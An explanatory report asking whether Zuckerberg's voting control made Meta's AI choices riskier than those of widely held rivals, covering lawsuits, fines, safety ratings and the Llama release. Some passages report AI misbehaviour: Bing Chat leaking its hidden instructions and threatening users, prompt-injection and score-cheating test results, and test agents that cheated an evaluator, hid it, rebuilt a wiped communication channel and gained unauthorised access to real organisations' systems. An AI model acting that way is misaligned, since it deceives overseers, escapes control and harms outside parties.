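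Shareholders have done somewhat better since 2019. That year Delaware's Supreme Court revived *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no system for monitoring food safety. Several other oversight claims have survived since, according to The D&O Diary. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to company officers, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Courts Beef Up Caremark Claims Involving Corporate Misconduct* explains, so Zuckerberg now owes it as chief executive as well as director. Shareholders still rarely win, but judges dismiss fewer cases early, which gives shareholders more leverage in settlement talks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and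 Directors* (2023). When the Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win.

Courts generally hold directors liable for poor oversight only when a law was broken, according to *Splitting Caremark* (2026). Even a catastrophic failure to monitor an ordinary business risk falls outside the duty of oversight. Shareholders expect the company to take risks, and judges do not want to punish directors in hindsight for risks that turned out badly. But directors have no authority to let a company break the law for profit, so they cannot defend that choice as a business judgement.

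A case about Boeing, which is widely held, shows how much room such lawsuits leave directors. On 13 August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over a door plug that blew out of a Boeing jet in January 2024. Boeing's directors had created an aerospace safety committee after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). The court regarded the warnings that shareholders cited as "yellow flags" at most. It also said that reports about problems under investigation may show that oversight is working, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Directors can therefore protect themselves by setting up a committee, as Meta's directors already have for risk, and reading its reports, whether or not it prevents an accident.

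Publishing Llama broke no American law specific to open weights in 2023 or 2024, so directors who approved it, or never heard of it, faced little legal risk under the duty of oversight. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery, in a case about the financial company B. Riley, held that directors' oversight duties do not extend to detecting wrongdoing at outside organisations. That would make it even harder to hold Meta's directors liable for what strangers did with a model. Directors could face more legal risk for training on pirated books or letting chatbots flirt with children, because copyright and consumer-protection laws may forbid those practices.

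Diversified investors cannot use the courts to protect the rest of their portfolios either. A shareholder sued Meta and Zuckerberg to try this, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit on 30 April 2024. According to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, the court held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that one company and need not protect their investments in other companies.

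None of these rules depends on how many votes Zuckerberg has. Equal voting rights for all shares might have made some lawsuits harder to bring. Shareholders who sue on a company's behalf usually have to show that its board could not have judged their claim impartially, which is easier to argue when directors owe their seats to Zuckerberg.

### The shareholders' privacy suit

Shareholders brought one oversight case against Zuckerberg to trial. They sued in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, accusing Facebook's directors and officers of letting the company repeatedly break its 2012 privacy agreement. In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the case, describing "alleged wrongdoing on a truly colossal scale". As SecurityWeek points out, he had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

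The trial opened on 16 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes it as the first trial of a *Caremark* claim. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. The shareholders had sought $8 billion. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, that their liability insurance covered it, and that the board would change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. The defendants denied every allegation. The court approved the settlement in 2026, but no court has decided whether the claims were true.

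The settlement was 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought, and insurers paid it, so it did little to frighten any director. Directors elected by outside shareholders would probably have had similar insurance.

The shareholders in the case claimed that the directors had overpaid in the $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to spare Zuckerberg from paying part of it himself, according to Claims Journal. Other shareholders would have borne most of any overpayment. If the claim is true, Zuckerberg's power over the board protected him at their expense and gave him less reason to fear the next scandal than he would have had without that power.

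### Fines, verdicts and the share price

Governments have taken far more from Meta than shareholders have, and most of the large sums date from 2026.

| Case | What happened | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, young people's safety | Jury verdict in March 2026, then a judge's order | $375 million and $567 million | Meta said it would appeal the order |
| 52 attorneys general, young people's mental health | Settlement on 26 August 2026, during a trial | Up to about $18.6 billion | No verdict or admission; subject to court approval |
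| New Mexico, privacy | Jury verdict on 25 September 2026, judge's order on 21 October | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

The attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the harm. Meta says it agreed to set default time limits for teenagers, block most of its apps to them overnight and submit to annual audits for five years. It will pay in yearly instalments over a decade, and about $5.3 billion of the total depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The case ended without a verdict, so the settlement is not a finding that Meta broke the law, according to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?*

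Both of New Mexico's cases against Meta led to jury findings, although appeals could overturn them. In the first, a jury found that Meta had misled users about young people's safety on its apps, according to Mesazhi's *Meta dënohet me 25 miliardë dollarë për mashtrim me Facebookun*. In the privacy case, a different jury found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its executives misleading and counted more than 43 million violations. The state asked for a penalty of at least $35 billion, while Meta argued for no more than about $3.4 billion.

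Meta's settlement with the attorneys general led to a $9.89 billion legal charge in the third quarter of 2026. The charge cut Meta's operating income for the quarter from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion, compared with $20.54 billion a year earlier. Meta also reported $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter. Yet it spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other equipment in the third quarter, more than three times the settlement charge.

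Investors reacted calmly to the settlement and the order. Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day of the settlement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. They traded 2% higher after the $25 billion order, before Meta had published its results. Legal costs barely came up on the call with investors that day, according to *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (Patton, 2026). New Mexico's lawyers had argued that the company would change only if its share price suffered.

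This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Meta had warned investors in October 2025 that the youth trials might bring a material loss, so its share price probably already allowed for one. The settlement also removed a much larger threat, since four of the states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion. But even if Meta loses every appeal, the sums in the table come to under 3% of its market value, and it can pay them from its profits.

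Zuckerberg would bear more of the $25 billion penalty than anyone else who takes part in Meta's decisions. His 13.4% share would be about $3.4 billion. A hired chief executive who owned a thousandth of the company would lose $25 million, and most outside directors would lose less. In purely financial terms, then, the people who run a company for dispersed owners have less to fear from a fine than he does.

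A hired chief executive might still be more cautious, for fear of losing his job. After Cambridge Analytica, outside shareholders tried to limit Zuckerberg's power. According to press counts, about 68% of outside votes in 2019 supported a proposal for an independent chair, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated it. With one vote per share, it would probably have passed. However, the vote came after the scandal, and an independent chair appointed then would have been most alert to privacy.

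Shareholders have little legal leverage over harms that do not reduce the share price. In October 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit that accused Meta of misleading investors about children's safety on its apps. The shareholder had not shown that investors lost money, according to Insurance Journal (2024). In March 2023 four institutional investors filed another oversight suit, over human trafficking on Meta's sites, The D&O Diary reported at the time. The Court of Chancery paused that suit in June 2024 until related cases in California and Texas ended, according to Montgomery (2024), in *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*.

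### Pirated books

Copyright is a direct test of whether the threat of lawsuits made widely held companies more careful, because several developers were tempted to use pirated books at about the same time. Books are valuable training data, and "shadow libraries" such as Library Genesis (LibGen) offer millions of them for free without the authors' permission.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, filed in 2023, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated books. According to an internal memo unsealed in January 2025, the AI team had approval to use LibGen after "escalation to MZ", which the plaintiffs read as Zuckerberg's personal consent. Other messages showed employees worrying that the files were pirated. The memo is evidence that the question reached Zuckerberg, but the court has not found that he acted unlawfully.

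Meta won the main part of the case in June 2025. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the authors had not given enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their work. He stressed that other authors with better evidence might win. He left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other people while downloading them.

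Anthropic, which has no controlling founder, also downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 another federal judge, William Alsup, held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Authors have also sued Nvidia and Apple, both widely held, alleging that they used a pirated collection called Books3. Those claims are unproven.

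It seems unlikely that a widely held Meta would have avoided pirated books. In the equal-vote version, the memo would still have gone to Zuckerberg. Directors who heard about it might have preferred to license the books. But $1.5 billion is small next to the cost of building leading models, and a board worried about falling behind could have accepted the risk. Supporters of the argument can reply that Anthropic and the others were younger or less experienced in this kind of lawsuit. That is a fair point about Anthropic but hardly applies to Apple.

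### Chatbots and children

Legal and reputational pressure would most plausibly have changed Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to minors. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal document that permitted Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Zuckerberg was therefore not solely responsible, and managers at a widely held Meta could have approved the same rules.

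In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general cited internal Meta messages in court papers for the state's case about young people's safety. The state alleged that Zuckerberg had wanted looser rules for AI companions than his safety staff proposed. It also cited an employee's message that managers had refused parental controls and said this was Mark's decision. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively and said they showed that Zuckerberg had ordered explicit chatbots to be kept from younger users. The jury's verdict that March concerned what Meta had told the public and did not settle who had set the chatbot rules.

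This case is stronger than the others for several reasons. Meta runs the chatbots, so it cannot blame their output on an unknown user. State consumer law already applies, and in New Mexico it allows fines of up to $5,000 for each violation. By early 2024 dozens of states had sued Meta over children's safety, so directors could not easily have claimed they had no warning. Outside shareholders had also already shown in their votes that they were concerned about child safety.

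The duty of oversight would also expose directors who knew that safety staff had warned of illegal harm to children, and did nothing, to much greater legal risk than directors who had approved Llama. An independent board could have required parental controls and stricter rules before launch without cancelling the product.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta did not protect him from this pressure. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, and accepted the restrictions in the states' settlement that August. Companies without a controlling founder can also make mistakes with vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

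The most likely benefit of an independent board would have been earlier action. If the state's account is right, staff were arguing for tighter limits by early 2024, nearly two years before Meta cut off teenagers' access. Directors with the power to overrule Zuckerberg could have imposed those limits then, if someone on the safety staff had been able to take the argument directly to the board.

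## What widely held rivals did under the same competition

Several of Meta's competitors had directors whom no founder could remove. These companies are the nearest thing to a control group, because they worked under the same laws, hired from the same small pool of researchers and faced the same commercial threat after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If they were more cautious than Meta, Zuckerberg's voting control probably made a difference, though they also differ from Meta in what they sell.

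### Who controls the rivals

Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and IBM are widely held. Their shares carry one vote each, and fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock are among their largest holders. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, still chairs its board but owns less than a tenth of the company.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, comes closest to the equal-vote version of Meta. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it with less than 4% of the votes in recent years. He resigned as chief executive and director in November 2026 with immediate effect, according to NVIDIA. Shareholders could have voted him off the board at any time, but they kept him even after the shares lost half their value in 2022. With 13% of the votes, Meta's founder might have been just as secure.

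Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, but a hired manager, Sundar Pichai, runs it. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI fit neither group. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust. OpenAI is still private, and a non-profit foundation appoints its directors. It applied to list in June 2026 but ruled out listing that year, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags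 AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first. It now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

### Ten companies side by side

The table's spending forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's running count of what the largest technology companies spend on equipment. The safety grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The model releases and framework dates come from the companies' own announcements.

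| Company | Notable open-weight release | Planned capital spending for 2026, Fitzgerald, October 2026 | First safety framework | Grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-4, January 2025: small | $170 billion | February 2025 | Not graded |
| Amazon | No leading language model | $220 billion | February 2025 | Not graded |
| Apple | OpenELM, April 2024: very small | Not covered | None | Not graded |
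| Nvidia | Nemotron-4, June 2024: large, behind the best | Not covered | 2025 | Not graded |
| IBM | Granite 3.0, October 2024: small | Not covered | None | Not graded |
| Alphabet | Gemma 3, March 2025: well below its best model | $195–205 billion | May 2024 | C |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024: near the frontier | $135–145 billion | February 2025 | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 2.5, August 2025: a year old | Not covered | February 2025 (draft) | F |
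| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025: near the frontier | Not covered | December 2023 | C |
| Anthropic | None | Not covered | September 2023 | C+ |

### How close the open models came to the frontier

Microsoft and IBM designed Phi and Granite to do limited jobs cheaply on modest hardware. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but neither company claimed that these models matched the best ones.

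Nvidia went further with Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model that came out five weeks before the largest Llama 3.1 model. Nvidia offered it mainly as a tool for producing training data. It was weaker than the best private models, but its release shows that a widely held company could publish a very large model. Several of Nvidia's next Nemotron models were modified versions of Llama. Nvidia gains when other people run AI models because they need its chips.

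In Meta's own tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched ten weeks earlier. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best private ones by about a year. On either measure, no widely held company published weights closer to the frontier than Meta's in 2023 or 2024.

OpenAI came about as close in August 2025. It reported that the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini, which it had launched less than four months before. But two days later it released GPT-5, which was stronger. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had postponed gpt-oss twice, the second time for more safety tests. OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the level the company classed as high risk. Meta's directors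 could have demanded the same test before approving Llama.

Founder control did not reliably lead to openness. Alphabet's founders could have published its Gemini models whatever other shareholders thought, but Google published only the smaller Gemma family. Musk's xAI published Grok 2.5 about a year after launching it, when it already had stronger models. Zuckerberg's votes may have protected his decision to publish Llama, but he wanted to publish it for other reasons, including Meta's business interests.

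### Similar spending under different owners

The widely held companies look much more like Meta in their spending. All four companies in Fitzgerald's count had higher spending plans in October 2026 than in January. Amazon and Alphabet had each added $20 billion, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Together, the four planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, a range that EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also reports.

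Of the four companies, Meta plans to spend the least on equipment in dollars but the most relative to revenue. The midpoint of its planned range is about 70% of its 2025 revenue, compared with about 56% for Microsoft, 50% for Alphabet and 31% for Amazon. These comparisons are rough, since Amazon's figure includes warehouses and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The other three companies also rent computing power to other businesses, so customers pay for part of what they build. Meta uses most of its equipment itself, so each dollar it spends carries more risk.

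Investors objected to this spending in the autumn. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value on 29 October 2026, after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet fell 13%, Amazon 7% and Meta 6%. AI investment left all three with negative cash flow for the quarter, including Amazon, where no shareholder has control. Microsoft's cash flow was positive. Microsoft did cut its forecast by $5 billion that month, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries by outside suppliers.

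Shareholders who cannot vote out a company's managers can still refuse to give it more money. Exame reports that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion and had cut its target to $20 billion by December because demand was weak. Investors compared OpenAI's quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion with Anthropic's $567 million. Such pressure could slow the AI race no matter who holds the votes, but it responds to losses, so a dangerous release that cost little would not have provoked it.

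### What the safety ratings measure

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published their first frameworks in February 2025 because they had promised at a summit in Seoul the previous May to publish by then. The shared deadline explains the timing better than ownership does.

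In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, based on standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. They recorded the supporting passage and their reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

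The governance scores are the most directly relevant to who can stop a release. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, which is widely held, scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, while Anthropic, which has a special structure, scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

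Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they warn that companies' written commitments may not match their practice. They marked whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. In an earlier round of ratings in July 2025, SaferAI, the organisation where they did this work, gave Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

The AI Safety Index compares companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including dangerous-capability tests, harm already caused, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced systems. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from published material, test results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, and each company's score is the average of their grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with 1.32 out of 4.3, behind Google DeepMind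 with 2.01.

None of the five widely held companies appears in the Index, so it cannot show whether they are safer than Meta. Grades varied widely among founder-controlled companies, with a C for Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta and an F for xAI. The experts found similar weaknesses at companies with different owners. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

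The five highest-ranked companies are also the five that answered the questionnaire. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also raise a company's grade by giving the experts more evidence in its favour. Either way, the Index partly measures how much a company tells outsiders.

Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a tracker of 17 such tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises the first results. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that the model had to read. They succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Another test counted how often models cheated to get a good score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of cases and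 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Google therefore had one of the best results in the first test and a very poor one in the second, under the same owners. (Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the company developed new tests with Nvidia, though it says that it controls its own findings.)

Nvidia's result is a reason not to assume that a widely held company would publish safer weights. In the tracker, open models were generally easier to manipulate, and anyone who runs one privately has to add the missing protection.

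### Bing Chat

Microsoft's Bing Chat shows how fast a widely held company can move when it sees a chance to take customers from a rival. Satya Nadella, a hired chief executive who owned a tiny fraction of Microsoft, presented the chatbot on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced its own, Bard. Bing Chat put an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, into Microsoft's search engine. Nadella told *The Verge* he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. More than a million people joined the waiting list within two days.

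Users quickly got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney. In long conversations it produced insults and threats. On 16 February *The New York Times* published a conversation in which it told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

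Microsoft had received warnings. Users in India had complained in November 2022 that a test version was rude, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to hurry. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review new products. In 2024 Microsoft first denied and then confirmed to *The New York Times* that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users before the board had reviewed the test. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording from October 2022 in which a Microsoft vice-president told staff that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very, very high". In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the remaining members of its ethics and society team but kept a separate office for responsible AI.

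Nadella already faced all the shareholder constraints that Zuckerberg would face if Meta's shares had equal votes. He launched the new Bing anyway, and Microsoft's shares rose about 4% that day. Alphabet's fell more than 7% the next day, after a Bard advertisement turned out to contain a factual mistake. Investors were partly punishing carelessness, but they also feared that Google was behind. Neither reaction gave a chief executive a reason to delay a release.

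The episode did little lasting damage, mainly because Microsoft was able to restrict the chatbot ten days after launch. It could not have done that with an open-weight release. Microsoft learned something about long conversations from the public, but its own test users had already given it reason to delay the launch.

### Apple's slower course

Apple best supports the view that a widely held Meta would have been more careful. It offered no rival to ChatGPT in 2023. In June 2024 it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, along with a version of its assistant Siri that would use personal information and act inside other apps. It advertised the new Siri with that autumn's iPhones, then postponed it in March 2025. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June that the first version had not been reliable enough. Apple had also suspended its AI news summaries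 in January, after the BBC complained about a false headline under the BBC's name.

Investors complained mostly that Apple was late. Its shares fell about 18% in the first half of 2025. In June shareholders sued, claiming that Apple had misled them about how soon the new Siri would be ready, and in July analysts at LightShed Partners called for Apple to replace Tim Cook as chief executive. Some investors wanted more openness about risk. In February 2024 a request for a report on Apple's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote, more support than Meta's outside shareholders gave the AI data report in 2025 or 2026. But no comparable campaign asked Apple to slow down.

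Apple changed managers and suppliers under this pressure but did not rush. It gave Siri to a different executive in March 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. It also stayed out of the contest to build data centres, spending about $13 billion on capital equipment in the financial year to September 2025 and about $90 billion on buying back its shares. By December 2025 the shares had recovered and were up about 9% for the year.

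Apple could wait because people kept buying iPhones and used other companies' chatbots on them. Meta was in a similar position in one respect, since advertising paid its bills whether or not it had the best model. A widely held Meta could therefore have followed Apple, licensed another company's model and returned more money to shareholders, in which case Llama would not have existed. But Apple's caution mainly protected its own customers and brand, and it delayed Siri because the product did not work well enough. Its record is therefore weak evidence that its directors would have refused to release a model that worked well but harmed other people.

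### Test agents that reached real systems

The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, where no single founder has Zuckerberg's power. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wiped its test agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had used to communicate. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new message board within days once the tests resumed. The agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

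Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. A laboratory could easily miss incidents this rare, about one in every 35,000 records, if it did not look for them.

Both companies had adopted unusual structures partly to protect safety from commercial pressure. Those structures did not prevent the accidents, and there is no reason to expect one vote per share to have done better. Preventing such accidents depends on engineers configuring test environments correctly and noticing strange traffic, work that directors seldom see. A board can insist that the company search its records afterwards and publish the result, as Anthropic did.

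A company that has reported no such incident may have had none, or may not have looked for any, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether Microsoft or Amazon ran safer tests. It does weaken the claim that removing a founder's control alone would have prevented accidents inside Meta.

### How far the comparison carries

Competition pushed widely held companies towards heavy spending and, in Microsoft's case, a hurried launch. A Meta with equal votes per share would have felt the same pressure. The evidence on spending is stronger than the evidence on launches, because Amazon and Microsoft made similar spending choices for several years while their shareholders could have replaced their boards.

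The evidence on open weights is much weaker, because most of the widely held companies had no frontier model of their own to publish in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models and had no right to publish their weights. Amazon invested in Anthropic and sold access to Claude, and Apple had only small models. The fact that these companies published nothing like Llama 3.1 does not show that their directors would have refused to. Nobody has observed a widely held company with a leading model, an advertising business and a chief executive who wants to give the model away.

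The companies that differ in ownership also differ in what they sell. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet sell access to models through their cloud services, so a strong free model would compete with their own products. Meta had no such service when it released Llama 2 and Llama 3, and giving all its shares equal votes would not have changed that. Nvidia, the widely held company that gains most when models are free, published the largest free model in the group. This suggests that what a company sells influenced its openness at least as much as who controlled it, but five companies are too few to separate the two effects.

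The rivals' choices also depended partly on Meta's. Nvidia built on Llama. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a strong open model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss that summer. If a more cautious Meta had withheld Llama, some of these companies might have published less, or one of them might have tried to take Meta's place.

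## Would a widely held Meta have released Llama openly?

No widely held rival had both a leading model and a chief executive who wanted to give it away, so the best evidence about Llama comes from Meta itself. Several people who took part in the release decisions have since described them, and they agree that Zuckerberg made the final decision on Llama 2 after his executives had argued about it for months.

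### A restricted release and a leak

Meta published its AI research long before Llama. In 2013 Zuckerberg asked Yann LeCun to set up a research lab, now called FAIR. LeCun wanted to stay in New York, keep his job at New York University and publish everything the lab did. In an interview, On With Kara Swisher's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (2024), LeCun says Zuckerberg replied that openness would be no problem because the company already gave away its platform software. Meta later also gave away PyTorch, its set of tools for building AI systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic use too.

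Meta's open release of an early language model went badly. In November 2022 FAIR released Galactica, trained on scientific texts, with a public demonstration. Galactica cited research papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut the demonstration down after three days of criticism, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve days later.

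Joe Spisak, a Meta product manager, says in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that the first Llama came from a small team at FAIR that worked on mathematics by day and on language models by night, using whatever computing time it could find. Several of its members soon left to found Mistral, a Paris company that also publishes models. *The New York Times* reported in December 2023 that Meta's legal and policy staff had resisted an earlier open model from Meta's Paris group, and that Zuckerberg helped overcome their resistance.

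Meta was more careful with Llama than with Galactica. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. LeCun explained on X that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". In the 2024 interview he instead cited legal uncertainty and said Meta did not know what people would do with the model.

The restriction failed within weeks, when the full model appeared on the message board 4chan and elsewhere. Meta sent takedown requests, with little effect. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, compared the attempt to contain the model to Swiss cheese. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, warned of a wave of personalised spam and phishing. In June, two American senators wrote to Zuckerberg about fraud, malware and harassment.

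A widely held Meta would probably have had the same experience, because managers had already chosen the cautious option and directors had little reason to demand anything stricter for a research project. The leak then weakened the case for caution about the next model, because people who wanted to misuse Meta's work already had a copy.

### How Zuckerberg settled the argument

The leak also showed Meta's leaders how many people wanted the model. Companies wrote to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, to ask them to release the next version openly. With an open model, a law firm could train its own specialised model, and a health-care company could check that its handling of patients' data complied with the law.

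About 40 people, "from Mark Zuckerberg down" in LeCun's words, then met for two hours every week for several months to discuss safety, the law and other consequences of release. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, wanted to publish Llama 2. Bosworth also argued vehemently for release, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which covers a later talk by LeCun. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if somebody used the model for a hacking spree.

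Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle", according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, whom he had put in charge of generative AI. Zuckerberg then told his staff to go ahead, and Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. LeCun has told this story at least three times with small differences, and in each version Zuckerberg makes the decision. But LeCun won the argument, so his account may make the opposition seem weaker than it was.

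Pineau has spoken publicly more about her reasons than about the meetings. After leaving Meta, she said on the podcast of Amii, a Canadian AI institute, that outsiders find flaws in open models, and that a field relying on a few similar models would share the same weaknesses. But she did not favour publishing everything, and she told Computer Weekly that FAIR had held back the image-generation part of the Chameleon model after a risk analysis because its safety measures were not mature enough. Meta's managers therefore sometimes refused or limited a release without an outside director telling them to.

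In mid-2023, Zuckerberg defended open release partly on the grounds that current models had limited capabilities, and said that Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder. A cautious board could have accepted that reasoning, provided that someone checked the capabilities of each new model.

### The largest model

By July 2024 Meta had already decided to publish Llama and was about to release Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to the best private models. Meta had trained that version on about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, using 16,000 specialised chips. Spisak would not give the cost but called the Llama 3 models "very expensive".

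He said there had been many meetings with Zuckerberg about the licence. Developers had long complained that they could not freely use the output of leading models to train their own. Meta decided to allow this, so developers could use the 405-billion-parameter model to train smaller ones, and Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business began offering tools to do so. When Spisak's interviewers asked for the main argument against publishing, he mentioned competitors, and said the worry had faded because Meta was moving so fast. He did not mention misuse in that answer, though elsewhere in the interview he said the team had done a lot of safety work.

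Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the release. He argued that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's and Google's phone software. He also argued that giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to models.

### What directors would have heard in favour

Most of the business case for releasing Llama openly follows from how Meta earns money. It had $135 billion of revenue in 2023, nearly all from advertising, and no cloud service through which to sell a model. Selling $1 billion of access to Llama a year would have raised its revenue by less than 1%. LeCun said that keeping a model private may make sense for a company that is ahead technically and expects to make its money from the model, and that neither applied to Meta.

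In return for that small loss, Meta could expect outside developers to improve the model and find cheaper ways to run it. Meta planned to spend up to $40 billion on equipment in 2024, so if their work had made that equipment even 3% more productive, the gain would have been worth about $1.2 billion. Spisak described how this had worked with PyTorch. Researchers elsewhere published new designs in a format Meta's engineers already used, so the company could test and adopt them quickly.

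A free model would also hurt rivals that charged for theirs. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that Zuckerberg did not want one or two companies to control all access to AI, and that giving the technology away was a way to prevent that. This strategy is much harder for a company that sells models, such as Mistral. Spisak pointed out that other firms could host Mistral's open models and undercut its prices, and he thought this was probably why Mistral had adopted a research-only licence for some of them.

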